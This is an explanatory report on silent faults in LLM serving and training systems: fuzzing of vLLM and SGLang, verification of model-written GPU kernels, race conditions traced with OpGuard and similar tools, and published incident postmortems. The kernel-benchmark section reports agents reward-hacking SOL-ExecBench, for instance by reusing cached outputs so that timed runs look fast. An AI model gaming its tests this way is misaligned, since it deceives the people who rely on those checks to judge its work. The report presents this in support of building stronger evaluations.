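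Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built GRIEF, a fuzzer for such faults. Each test input is a timed sequence of events in which clients send, cancel or abandon requests. GRIEF changes the timing, inserts or removes events, and joins parts of different sequences. It monitors delays, memory use and cache activity, and keeps the sequences that put the server under unusual strain. It can also repeat the same prompt alongside different requests, so a change in the answer suggests a fault in the server.

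A changed answer may come from rounding if two tokens were nearly tied. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious request without random sampling and finds the first token that differs. It dismisses the case if the original token was almost as likely as the new one in the replay, and treats the difference as a fault if the original token was very unlikely. For some faults, GRIEF also checks the cache and reports an anomaly there only if at least two thirds of the repeat runs reproduce it.

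In eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities, according to Zhao and colleagues. Developers confirmed ten, and two received CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only 13:

| Type of failure | Found | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or poor isolation between requests | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other users' requests | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

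The crash involved SGLang's handling of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a model. GRIEF took about two minutes to find a sequence of 53 events that crashed the server, although every request in it was valid. In the slowdown case, one client sent valid requests to vLLM one at a time. Other users normally waited about 12 milliseconds for their first token, but during the 47-minute test only 16 of their requests received one.

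The cache corruption is the most relevant to model behaviour. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, school mathematics problems under three conditions: alone, next to an ordinary request, and next to a request that triggered the bug. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits, then twice as many, then another 15. The model correctly answered 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten when it ran next to the triggering request. The wrong answers were written fluently, and the server reported no error.

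In another problem, the model reached the right answer, 20, then expressed doubt about it and repeated the calculation until it ran out of space. Triggering requests with three unrelated texts produced exactly the same corrupted answers, so the bug did not let an attacker choose what the model wrote.

These trials are good evidence that a serving fault can change a model's answers, because the researchers compared the same prompts with and without the trigger. The answers stayed correct when the prompts ran alongside ordinary requests, so the trials don't show how often the bug would occur in normal use. The researchers tested mathematics but didn't test refusals.

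### How benchmarks check model-written kernels

Language models now write many kernels, and automatic tests often determine which ones are kept. *KernelBench* (2025) is an early benchmark in which models replace PyTorch code with GPU kernels. When it appeared, most models got more than 70% of their kernels wrong, while the reasoning models o1 and R1 got less than 55% wrong. By mid-2026 the strongest models could pass most of its tasks, so weaknesses in its tests mattered more.

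KernelBench tests a kernel on five random inputs of the same shape for each task and compares its outputs with PyTorch's. Its developers later found that a kernel could pass without computing anything if it reused memory that already held suitable values. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* added random inputs from a wider range of distributions and guidance for spotting physically impossible speeds.

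SOL-ExecBench has stricter tests. It contains 235 problems taken from 124 AI models, and each problem usually has about 16 input shapes. The evaluator runs several trials with different random inputs and rejects outputs with invalid numbers or unexpected zeros. A kernel that fails gets no credit for speed. Lin and colleagues still flagged 14.5% of their agents' submissions for reward hacking, which means gaming the test instead of doing the task. Some agents stored the answer from the first run and returned it again during the timed runs.

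One of the exploits was also a stream error that can occur in ordinary code. An agent recorded a series of GPU operations for later replay, but its kernel ran on a different stream and so was not recorded. The first pass computed the correct values and wrote them to the output. The replays did no work and left those values in place, so they appeared extremely fast. In a real model, each replay would have returned the answer for an old input.

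*KernelBenchX* (2026) tested models on 176 tasks and found that success depended strongly on the type of task. All five methods compared failed on 72% of the tasks that combine several operators in one kernel. When models revised their failed kernels, they mostly made small local repairs, which helped the code compile but improved its numerical correctness less.

### Planted errors and audits

To measure what a weak test misses, Sarkar assembled 15 correct kernels and 9 with planted errors of kinds that language models are known to make when they write kernels. Some were in Triton and others were simplified CPU versions. Sarkar reports that all 9 faulty kernels passed a conventional test with one fixed shape, while a stricter test with varied shapes and 64-bit references caught all 9 and accepted all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar then added one correct and one faulty version of FlashAttention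 and repeated the stricter test on five types of GPU, and it classified every kernel correctly on each.

The softmax error depends on the input's shape. Kernels often process data in blocks whose length is a power of two, so a row of three scores leaves one slot of a four-slot block empty. Correct code fills that slot with −∞, which adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the total, but the faulty kernel fills it with 0, which adds e⁰ = 1. If all three scores are 0, each probability should be 1/3, but the kernel returns 1/4. A row of 256 scores leaves no empty slot, so the kernel returns the right answer. The kernel failed 13 of 30 tests with mixed shapes, 6 of 10 with awkward shapes and none of 10 with regular shapes.

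Most of the other planted errors affect almost every shape. Sarkar says the conventional test missed them because its tolerance was larger than the errors, but this is hard to accept for some of them. One kernel leaves out a factor of 0.5 in GELU, a common activation function, so it returns about 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. A test would need an unreasonably wide tolerance to miss this. The shape-dependent errors are therefore the stronger evidence against tests like KernelBench's.

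Because Sarkar planted the errors, the study doesn't show how often real models make them. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, examined 2,638 machine-written kernels that a public system had accepted as correct. The audit applied twelve checks, several of which don't depend on a numerical tolerance. For example, a kernel fails if it returns an ordinary number where the true answer is infinite, breaks when the input shape changes, or gives different results from run to run. Shrestha found that 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one check, and 39.5% were broken in ways that would count as errors at any tolerance.

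Li and colleagues obtained similar figures with KernelAudit, but they counted more kinds of failure. They assessed six existing test systems on 716 kernels, including some they had built as controls. Among the accepted kernels for which the audit was conclusive, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the audit. Failures included calls to forbidden library routines and misleading timing, so many of these kernels may have computed the right answer. The test systems also rejected between 5.2% and 12.2% of the kernels that passed the audit.

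Stricter testing leaves fewer kernels to use. When Li and colleagues used their audit to choose kernels for 232 tasks, it approved a kernel for only 62 (27%), and at most 3.2% of the approved kernels were unsafe. The existing systems supplied kernels for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but 15% to 41% of their choices were unsafe.

These audits all test kernels in isolation, so they don't show how an error would affect training. Shrestha came closer to testing this with a new kernel for the backward pass of gated linear recurrences, a family of alternatives to attention. Shrestha checked the kernel against a double-precision reference, then used it to train five models of that family.

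### Proofs about generated kernels

A proof can cover inputs that no test has tried. TensorLean, a tool from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, checks kernels in NVIDIA's PTX code. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports that TensorLean proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs. A kernel without a proof may still be correct, since the tool may have failed to find one. Because TensorLean checks PTX, it can catch errors introduced by the compiler that produced the PTX, but not by the one that turns the PTX into machine code.

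Other proofs show only that a kernel is free of undefined behaviour. Pasham (2026), in *Provably Safe and Fast GPU Kernels in Rust*, presents an early version of a tool that proves that a kernel stays within its memory, that it has no races in shared memory, and that all its threads reach each barrier. Pasham points out that a kernel that passes these checks can still subtract where it should add. An output test would find that mistake at once but could easily miss a race.

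### Faults that depend on timing

Passing an output test is weak evidence that a kernel has no rare race conditions. Suppose a race makes one launch in 1,000 return a wrong result. The kernel will pass five independent runs 99.5% of the time and 30 runs 97% of the time. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A training job with 60 layers and 100,000 steps might launch the kernel six million times and get about 6,000 wrong results.

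The real chance of detection may be lower, because test runs do not randomly sample the conditions of actual use. A benchmark usually runs one kernel at a time on an otherwise idle GPU, so the threads may run in almost the same order every time. SOL-ExecBench also fixes the GPU's clock speed and forbids additional streams. These rules make timings fairer, but they remove some of the conditions in which a race could appear.

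A tolerance makes races even harder to detect, because a race that replaces a correct value with a plausible wrong one, like those in *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, may change the output by less than the tolerance. Comparing repeated runs bit by bit avoids this problem, but it reveals a race only if the race occurs in some runs and not in others.

Sarkar's perfect score does not show whether the method can detect race conditions, because the planted errors were all logic errors and every failure could be replayed exactly from a stored random seed. GRIEF varies the timing of requests, but it reports only faults it can reproduce, so it may discard a race that occurs once in thousands of runs.

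Testers are more likely to catch a race condition if they run other work on the GPU at the same time, add random delays, and repeat tests on several chips. To rule one out, they need a race detector or a proof that covers every possible order of execution.

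## Errors traced in real training runs

A race condition that escapes testing can end up in a training run, where engineers may notice only an odd-looking training curve. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces one such race from the first visible symptom back to the faulty kernel. The paper, from the University of Michigan and ByteDance, covers 19 other failures in ByteDance's training runs.

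### A race in a thousand-GPU run

ByteDance was training a vision-language model on about a thousand GPUs when, after more than 3,000 steps, the gradient norm triggered an alert. Experienced developers spent five days repeating the run, toggling options and swapping kernels, but made no progress.

The fault was in the kernel that computes gradients for the embedding table. A race in this kernel corrupted a few rows of the table's gradient, and only when a batch contained certain rare patterns of tokens. Zhou and colleagues later compared the faulty run with a correct one:

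| Point in training | What went wrong | Visible difference |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3,080, backward pass | One GPU computed a few wrong gradient values | None |
| Step 3,080, weight update | Those values changed that GPU's part of the embedding table | None |
| Step 3,081 | The forward pass used the wrong weights | Loss differed by 0.00001, gradient norm by 0.0000016 |
| Later steps | Most GPUs came to hold wrong values | The loss curves separated |

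The loss was above 4 at this stage, so a difference of 0.00001 was about two parts in a million, too small to see on a loss curve.

The error spread because of tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers among a group of GPUs. Each GPU held part of the embedding table, and the GPUs combined their results in every forward pass, so one GPU's wrong weights affected the whole group and all later layers.

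The developers also examined the forward pass in which the symptom appeared, but the race had occurred in the backward pass before it. When they repeated the run, the symptom appeared at other steps and in other layers. The paper describes the symptom inconsistently. Its introduction mentions the gradient-norm alert, but its tables list a diverging loss with a normal gradient norm.

The bug came back in a later run, around step 1,535, and this time the engineers used OpGuard, a tool that finds the first operation at which two runs differ. An early version did not cover this backward kernel, so it flagged the next operation that read the damaged embedding weights. The engineers then added one line of code to the gradient calculation, which made the runs agree again and confirmed where the error came from, and one more test identified the kernel.

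The engineers estimated that OpGuard reduced the search from five days to 15 minutes. But the five days run from the first report of the problem to a proposed fix, while the 15 minutes cover only reading and confirming OpGuard's results, not repeating the training run to produce them.

### The PyTorch code behind the race

The faulty kernel is part of PyTorch. Zhou and colleagues trace the race condition to six lines of `Embedding.cu`, from a 2018 change that replaced outdated instructions for exchanging values within a warp. The bug was about seven years old. They describe the kernel as still in active use and cite no fix.

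PyTorch chooses between two methods for this gradient, depending on how many token positions it has to process. In simplified form:

```
if (num_indices <= limit)
    small_batch_kernel();     // the path with the race
else
    sort_then_sum();          // a different set of kernels
```

PyTorch's *Optimization of the Embedding and Embedding-Bag CUDA Kernel* shows an early version of the code, with a limit of 768 tokens for the small-batch kernel. That change rewrote the method for larger batches and kept the small-batch kernel. A later change, *Increase token count threshold for calling thrust sort in embedding backward*, raised the limit because the small-batch kernel was usually faster. With 2,048 tokens and 1,024 numbers per embedding, for example, it took 0.79 milliseconds on a V100 GPU, compared with 0.92 for the large-batch method. The small-batch kernel also allowed PyTorch to record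 the GPU operations for later replay.

The description of that change gives a new limit of 6,144, while the OpGuard paper's diagram of the race shows 3,072. With either limit, an optimisation probably sent many more batches through the faulty code. A test with a batch above the limit would not have run the faulty kernel.

Two runs with default settings can differ without this race or any other bug. In the forum thread *Embedding became non-deterministic in PyTorch 2.11*, a user reported that some models no longer gave repeatable results after an upgrade, and suspected a new kernel for the embedding gradient. A PyTorch developer replied that PyTorch guarantees repeatable results only in its deterministic mode.

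### How bitwise alignment works

OpGuard's method, bitwise alignment, compares a suspect run with a reference run and finds the longest initial stretch in which all corresponding tensors are bit-for-bit identical. The reference may be an older version of the software, the same job with one option changed, or a repeat of the suspect run.

Correct runs must agree exactly for this to work, so OpGuard removes the usual sources of variation:

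- Both runs start from the same checkpoint and use the same random seeds and training examples in the same order.
- Both use the deterministic modes of PyTorch and NVIDIA's libraries, with the same number formats.
- The GPUs combine their partial sums in a fixed order.

OpGuard does not control thread timing or the design of custom kernels. Zhou and colleagues hold that a correct kernel should give the same bits whatever order its threads run in, so they treat any remaining difference as a sign of a bug. Like other bit-by-bit comparisons, this standard also rejects correct kernels that use atomic floating-point additions. A mismatch is therefore strong evidence that something in the software or hardware depends on timing, but engineers still have to find out whether the cause is a race.

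Next, OpGuard runs both programs for a few steps to find operations they share, such as a linear layer, a normalisation or an attention block. It compares only the inputs and outputs of these operations. Two correct programs may use different kernels and temporary arrays inside an attention block, but they should pass the same result to the next layer.

Saving all these tensors would take far too much time and storage, so OpGuard computes a 32-bit fingerprint of each. It divides the tensor's data into 32-bit pieces and combines them with XOR, an operation that returns 1 wherever an odd number of the pieces have a 1. With three pieces of only four bits each, the fingerprints would look like this:

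| Case | Data | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0101, 0011, 1000 | 1110 |
| One wrong bit | 0101, 0010, 1000 | 1111 |
| Two pieces swapped | 0011, 0101, 1000 | 1110 |
| The same bit wrong in two pieces | 0100, 0010, 1000 | 1110 |

A single wrong bit always changes the fingerprint, but random corruption of many bits goes undetected about once in four billion cases. Summing the tensor's values would be much less sensitive. In tests with 16-bit formats, a sum often failed to detect corruption until it affected dozens of rows, while the fingerprint changed after one or two.

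The fingerprint misses the last two cases in the example. A race condition that writes correct results to the wrong positions could swap two rows without changing the fingerprint. A later operation that treats the positions differently would usually produce different numbers, so OpGuard might still detect the fault, but it would identify the wrong operation as the source. Zhou and colleagues saw identical errors cancel out once, in a model with two copies of the same embedding table. If engineers suspect a reordering, they can save the full tensors for a small part of the run.

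OpGuard then matches the two lists of fingerprints. They rarely line up exactly, because one program may merge two operations or run them in a different order. The tool first pairs operations that are easy to identify and uses these pairs to divide the lists into short sections. It then finds the best match within each section, leaving out operations with no counterpart. In a test on nine pairs of runs, including one pair from different training programs, it reached the expected operation every time.

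Finally, OpGuard checks the matched pairs in order and reports the first mismatch, along with the GPU, the stream and the line of Python code. A new model typically produces two to ten harmless mismatches at first, for example in unused padding. An engineer can dismiss each in two or three minutes and add a rule to ignore it. After this preparation, Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms in the 20 production cases.

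### How measurement can hide a race

Monitoring slows down training, and the cost depends on how much the tool records:

| Method | Running time compared with normal training |
|---|---|
| OpGuard, checking only communication between GPUs | 1.00 to 1.01 times |
| OpGuard, skipping a list of trusted operations | 1.25 to 1.44 times |
| OpGuard, checking every shared operation | 1.78 to 1.94 times |
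| A tracer that repeatedly makes the whole GPU synchronise | 3.75 times |
| Saving every tensor in full | About 3,000 times |

Engineers use the mode with the least overhead to look for faulty hardware during normal training. To track down a software bug, they usually start with the trusted list and check every operation only if that doesn't find it.

When a bug is a race condition, a tracer's effect on timing can matter more than the slowdown it causes. Zhou and colleagues replaced parts of OpGuard with simpler alternatives and counted how many of the 20 production bugs it could still locate exactly. With the synchronising tracer, it located 16. The other four stopped occurring because the tracer changed how operations overlapped, so an engineer using only that tracer could have concluded that the software was correct.

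The other alternatives also did worse than the full tool. OpGuard located 14 bugs exactly when it used sums instead of XOR fingerprints, and only two when it relied on 40 checks engineers had placed by hand. Without the controls on randomness and rounding, it had to allow a tolerance. It located ten bugs exactly with a tolerance of 0.00001 and seven with a tolerance of 0.001.

OpGuard's checks also take time, so they could hide a race. The tool reduces this risk by running each check in the same stream as the operation it examines, without adding waits between streams. It located all 20 bugs in the study, but when a run shows no errors, engineers cannot tell whether the checks have hidden a race.

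Repeating a job on fewer machines can hide the fault. In one hardware incident, a fault appeared in a run on 1,024 machines but not in a repeat on 512, because the smaller run left out the defective machine. Smaller runs also use memory and schedule work differently. The engineers used fewer machines for 12 of the 20 production cases, but the full number for three of the five synchronisation errors.

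### Causes of the 20 production failures

Zhou and colleagues give a root cause for each failure. Grouped by those descriptions, a quarter were synchronisation errors:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 6 | A validation step overwrote tensors that training still needed |
| Synchronisation error | 5 | A kernel used shared memory before a barrier |
| Precision or rounding | 4 | Two versions of an optimiser added numbers differently |
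| Wrong or inconsistent setting | 2 | Someone had left a deterministic option off |
| Faulty hardware | 2 | One wrong bit sent a token to the wrong part of the network |
| Kernel with varying results, no further cause given | 1 | An attention kernel for inputs of different lengths |

Some of these errors were not bugs in the usual sense. In one case involving numerical precision, two types of machine connected their GPUs differently, so they added partial sums in a different order. Both results were valid, but the loss curves drifted apart, and engineers took three days to find out why.

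The five synchronisation errors include races inside kernels and races between streams:

| Bug | What lacked the right order | Symptom | First difference | Search without OpGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accesses in PyTorch's embedding-gradient kernel | Loss diverged | Step 3,080 | 5 days |
| 4 | A format conversion and work on the default stream | Results varied from run to run | Step 35 | 5 days |
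| 16 | A shared-memory read and a barrier in a custom embedding-gradient kernel | Drift began at the same step every time | Step 220 | 8 days |
| 17 | A transfer of stored activations to the GPU and work on the default stream | Small, persistent drift | Step 1 | 2 days |
| 18 | Shared-memory use and a barrier in a Triton attention kernel | Occasional NaNs or drift | Step 95 | 4 days |

Bug 16 shows that repeatability doesn't rule out a race condition. Its drift began at the same step in every run, as a logic error's would, and it took longer to find than the other four. Bug 18 occurred in a kernel written in Triton, where the compiler normally inserts the barriers. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the compiler left one out.

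The 25% share is higher than in any of the bug-report surveys, but it does not measure how common these errors are in training, because engineers turned to OpGuard only after simpler checks had failed. Those checks are more likely to find the cause of a consistent logic error than of an intermittent race.

A defective chip can cause failures that look much like software bugs. In one case, the model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. Training occasionally crashed on one group of machines because two arrays in the backward pass had different shapes. Engineers spent 14 days on the problem. OpGuard traced the failure to a single wrong bit that had sent a token to the wrong group of experts during the forward pass, about 30 operations before the shape mismatch appeared. Repeated tests of that operation then confirmed silent data corruption.

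By the time of the paper, the tool had found 21 machines with such defects, all of which had passed the manufacturers' health checks. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a separate ByteDance tool that dealt with 40 incidents of this kind. It replays the original training job with the same data because some defects appear only with particular inputs.

Zhou and colleagues also applied OpGuard to ten public bug reports and found the first faulty operation in eight of them. Two of these were stream races, one reported to DeepSpeed and the other to GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models. In both, one stream combined gradients from several GPUs while the default stream was still working with the same memory, as in the DeepSpeed errors with missing waits. To get a correct reference run for OpGuard, the researchers removed the race by switching off the overlap between computation and communication.

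### Comparing runs within a tolerance

*TTrace*, an earlier tool from Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025), allows for rounding instead of removing it. It compares training on many GPUs with the same training on a single GPU, where the program is simpler and less likely to contain a mistake. The team recommends running this check on a smaller version of the model before the real run begins.

Monitoring the loss curve is not enough to catch every bug quickly. In one case, a program that split the embedding table among several GPUs selected the wrong embeddings for some tokens. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct run.

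TTrace needs only one training step. It first runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with inputs changed by about as much as rounding would change them. The resulting differences set a separate tolerance for each tensor inside the network. TTrace then runs the program on many GPUs, reassembles the divided tensors and looks for differences from the single-GPU run that exceed these tolerances. To locate a bug, it gives each part of the network the same input in both versions, so an error in one layer cannot affect the next. Jiang and colleagues used TTrace to detect 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM.

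TTrace measures the relative error of a whole tensor:

relative error = size of the difference / size of the reference tensor

Here, "size" means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose a tensor has a million entries, each equal to 1 or −1, so its size is √1,000,000 = 1,000. If a race replaces one entry with 0, the difference has size 1 and the relative error is 0.1%. Rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to about 0.4%, so the error could easily fall within a tolerance based on rounding, but it would change OpGuard's fingerprint.

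Zhou and colleagues tested TTrace on their 20 production failures, and it flagged 11, which are separate from its 11 known Megatron-LM bugs. On average, it narrowed the search to about seven parts of the network containing 46 kernels. It missed very small errors and intermittent races between streams. Recording complete tensors also changed the timing enough to make some races harder to reproduce.

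The comparison was somewhat uneven. Only four of the failures came from programs that could run on one GPU, so Zhou and colleagues had to supply a different kind of reference for the rest. They also tested a competing tool on cases their own tool had already solved. Still, the misses are to be expected from any test with a tolerance.

### Rules learned from healthy runs

*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TrainCheck, a tool that learns rules called training invariants. It learns them from training programs that work correctly, such as PyTorch's official examples, so it does not need a reference run of the same model. For instance, if several GPUs hold copies of the same weights, the copies should stay equal.

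TrainCheck records function calls and changes to the model during a healthy run. It then fills in general templates, such as "these two values are always equal", and keeps the rules that hold throughout the recording. It also works out when each rule applies. For example, copies of a normalisation layer should be equal on every GPU, but the parts of an attention layer split across GPUs should not. During a new training run, the tool checks the rules continuously and reports any violation.

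Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors in training, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. It also found six previously unknown bugs. Developers confirmed all six and had fixed three by publication.

A bug in gradient clipping, which scales down gradients when their norm exceeds a limit, affected the training of BLOOM-176B. Hugging Face trained this language model, which has 176 billion weights, in 2022 on 384 A100 GPUs for three and a half months. To reduce communication between GPUs, each GPU in a tensor-parallel group kept its own copy of the small normalisation layers. DeepSpeed's optimiser clipped the gradients of these layers only on the first GPU.

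Suppose a training run uses the simplest form of gradient descent, the clipping limit is 1 and the gradient norm is 2, so every gradient should be halved. A normalisation weight is 1.00, its gradient is 0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1. The first GPU halves the gradient and computes 1.00 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98, while the others use the full gradient and compute 1.00 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The copies of the weight now differ, and every later step that needs clipping can move them further apart.

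This was a logic error, not a race condition. Training continued normally because each GPU used its own copy, and neither the loss nor the accuracy looked wrong. The problem would have become obvious only when someone merged the copies into one model to use it, or changed how the model was divided among GPUs.

The developers noticed the error after ten days, while investigating something else. Accounts of the repair time differ. The paper gives nine more days to merge the weights and limit the damage, but elsewhere gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair. In slides for a talk, Jiang and colleagues give four more days to diagnose and fix it.

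To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model trained on program code. Merging the copies increased the loss, and the increase was larger after more training:

| Training steps | Increase in validation loss | Increase in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1.14% | 2.74% |
| 4,000 | 3.05% | 4.67% |

After 4,000 steps, perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 4.79% higher on the test data with the bug. This is direct evidence that a silent framework bug can make a model worse, although the researchers give no range across repeated runs. The result does not show that BLOOM's released version was worse, because the developers found the error before anyone used or fine-tuned the model.

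A rule that copies of a parameter must stay equal would have caught the BLOOM bug early, but it would probably have missed ByteDance's embedding race. In that run, the GPUs of a tensor-parallel group held different parts of the embedding table, so they had no copies to compare. If other groups held copies of the same part, the GPUs would normally have averaged their gradients before the update, so every copy would have received the same wrong gradient and stayed equal.

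### Effects on the finished models

None of these researchers tested how a faulty training run changed the finished model's behaviour, such as how it answered questions or whether it refused dangerous requests. Zhou and colleagues measured tensors, losses and gradient norms, and TTrace's developers made similar measurements. The small BLOOM experiment went further, but it measured only how well the model predicted text.

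A gap between two loss curves is weak evidence of damage. Each update depends on the previous weights, so even a harmless rounding difference can grow over many steps. The ByteDance comparison shows that the race changed the weights, but not that it made them worse. The published plot of the loss difference runs to step 3,450 on a scale marked in thousandths, while the loss itself was above 4, so any effect on the average loss appears to have been small over those 370 steps.

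A small average could still hide damage to particular tokens. The race depended on rare token patterns, so it may have affected the same few embedding rows repeatedly. If the tokens for those rows came from a rarely used language, the model might have become worse at that language. Researchers could check this by finding the affected rows and testing the model on text that contains their tokens, but Zhou and colleagues did not publish such a test.

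Fully measuring the effect of the race condition would require two finished models, one trained with it and one without. Researchers would also need several correct runs with different random seeds to measure how much models differ by chance. These runs would be very expensive on a thousand GPUs, and a company that finds a bug has good reason to fix it instead of completing the faulty run.

Companies also publish few such cases. Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent training errors with known causes for the TrainCheck paper, and only two came from industrial reports.

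## Errors traced in models serving users

Several companies have published accounts of faults in deployed models after customers complained about the results. One concerns ChatGPT, which began to produce nonsense on February 20, 2024. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to a change meant to improve the user experience, which introduced a bug into the step where the model picks its next token. The inference kernels gave wrong results in certain GPU configurations, and the model chose slightly wrong numbers. Each number stands for a token, and neighbouring numbers often stand for unrelated tokens, so a small error can put a completely wrong word into a sentence.

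Seven minutes after announcing an investigation, OpenAI reported that it had identified the issue, probably helped by how obvious the symptom was. It said ChatGPT was back to normal about seven and a half hours later. OpenAI did not name the kernel or the type of mistake, so the cause could have been a race condition, a logic error or a miscompilation.

### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A much more detailed account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025. Users of Anthropic's model, Claude, began to report worse answers in early August. The company could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its engineers found three separate bugs:

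| Fault | Models affected | Start | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | August 5 | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 (only until August 28), Sonnet 4 | August 25 | September 2 |
| Compiler error in token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus |

The routing error sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for prompts of up to a million tokens, and did not involve kernels. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests among its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had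 many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the company's TPU servers. A performance optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. A user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic does not say how the optimisation went wrong, so it is unclear whether timing played a part.

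### How a workaround hid a compiler error

The third fault affected the step that chooses the next token. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and then picks one of them at random. The models are too large for one chip, so Anthropic's TPU software has to sort probabilities spread across many chips. To find the most probable tokens quickly, it used approximate top-k, an operation that returns the highest values in a list but may get the lowest of those values wrong.

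In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting at which a model should always choose that token. They added a workaround for this case.

They later traced the symptom to a mixture of number formats. The models compute token probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but the TPU's vector unit works in 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that produces TPU code, is therefore allowed by default to run some operations in 32-bit precision. Two operations that should agree on the most probable token may then disagree.

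Anthropic gives no figures, but a made-up example shows how a token can disappear. Suppose the next word is "Paris" with probability 0.4004 or "Lyon" with probability 0.4000. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, so both probabilities round to 0.40039. A 32-bit operation therefore ranks Paris first, but a 16-bit operation ranks the two words equally. If the program uses the highest 32-bit probability, 0.4004, as the cutoff for the 16-bit probabilities, it discards both words because 0.40039 is below the cutoff.

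In August 2025, the engineers rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. They believed they had fixed the root cause, so they removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, in which approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on a CPU.

An approximate top-k that drops a few improbable tokens does little harm, but dropping the most probable one can change the answer completely. If four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, dropping the first and rescaling the rest to sum to 100% raises the second token's probability from 6% to 60%.

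The bug was hard to reproduce. According to Anthropic, its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A compiler error can produce these symptoms, which resemble those of a race condition. Batch sizes vary with server load, so the same prompt does not always lead to the same computation. Adding a debugging operation also changes the program that the compiler optimises, so it may generate different machine code for the faulty part.

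Engineers confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. They rolled back the change for Opus 3 because users' complaints matched the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they could not reproduce the bug in that model. They then switched to exact top-k and moved more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency.

### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Before a change reaches all users, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests, and tries the change on a small group. None of these checks revealed the problems users were reporting. One reason, according to Anthropic, was that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A single wrong token may make a sentence less clear without changing the final answer that a benchmark scores.

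Benchmark scores are also noisy. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and a fault ruins 0.8% of its answers, its score falls by only 0.64 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The routing error was even harder to detect this way, because it does not affect a benchmark run on correctly assigned servers. Anthropic had been running regular evaluations, and afterwards decided to run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

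The bugs overlapped, and each had different symptoms on different platforms, which added to the confusion. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults occurred. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, initially reported two separate issues and described the routing error as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem added a third issue and put the share of requests affected by the routing error at 16% in the worst hour.

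Faults outside the software that runs the model can look similar to users. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes in its products. Claude Code had a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The instruction caused a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company's inference systems were working normally, so complaints about a model's quality are weak evidence of a kernel fault until someone traces the cause.

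### Two races under heavy load

The clearest case of synchronisation errors reaching users comes from Zhipu AI, a Chinese company that serves its GLM-5 models to programming agents. The news article *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises the company's 2026 technical blog post about the problem. Users had reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters during complex programming tasks. Engineers could not reproduce these errors in their standard test environment. After weeks of investigation, they simulated the live system under heavier load, and errors appeared in three to five of every 10,000 requests.

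The main cause was a race over the KV cache of already processed text. Like many large services, Zhipu uses separate servers for two stages of the work. Prefill servers process the prompt and write the cache into the memory of decode servers, which generate the answer. If a request ended early, a decode server could give its part of the cache to someone else while a prefill server was still writing to it. In simplified form:

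| Time | Prefill server | Decode server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starts sending request A's data to slot 7 | Waits for the data |
| 2 | Is still sending | Cancels A and gives slot 7 to request B |
| 3 | Writes the last of A's data to slot 7 | Reads slot 7 to answer B |

The model then bases its answer to request B partly on request A's text. The engineers fixed this by making the decode server notify the prefill server when it cancels a request, then wait for confirmation that no writes are in progress before reusing the slot.

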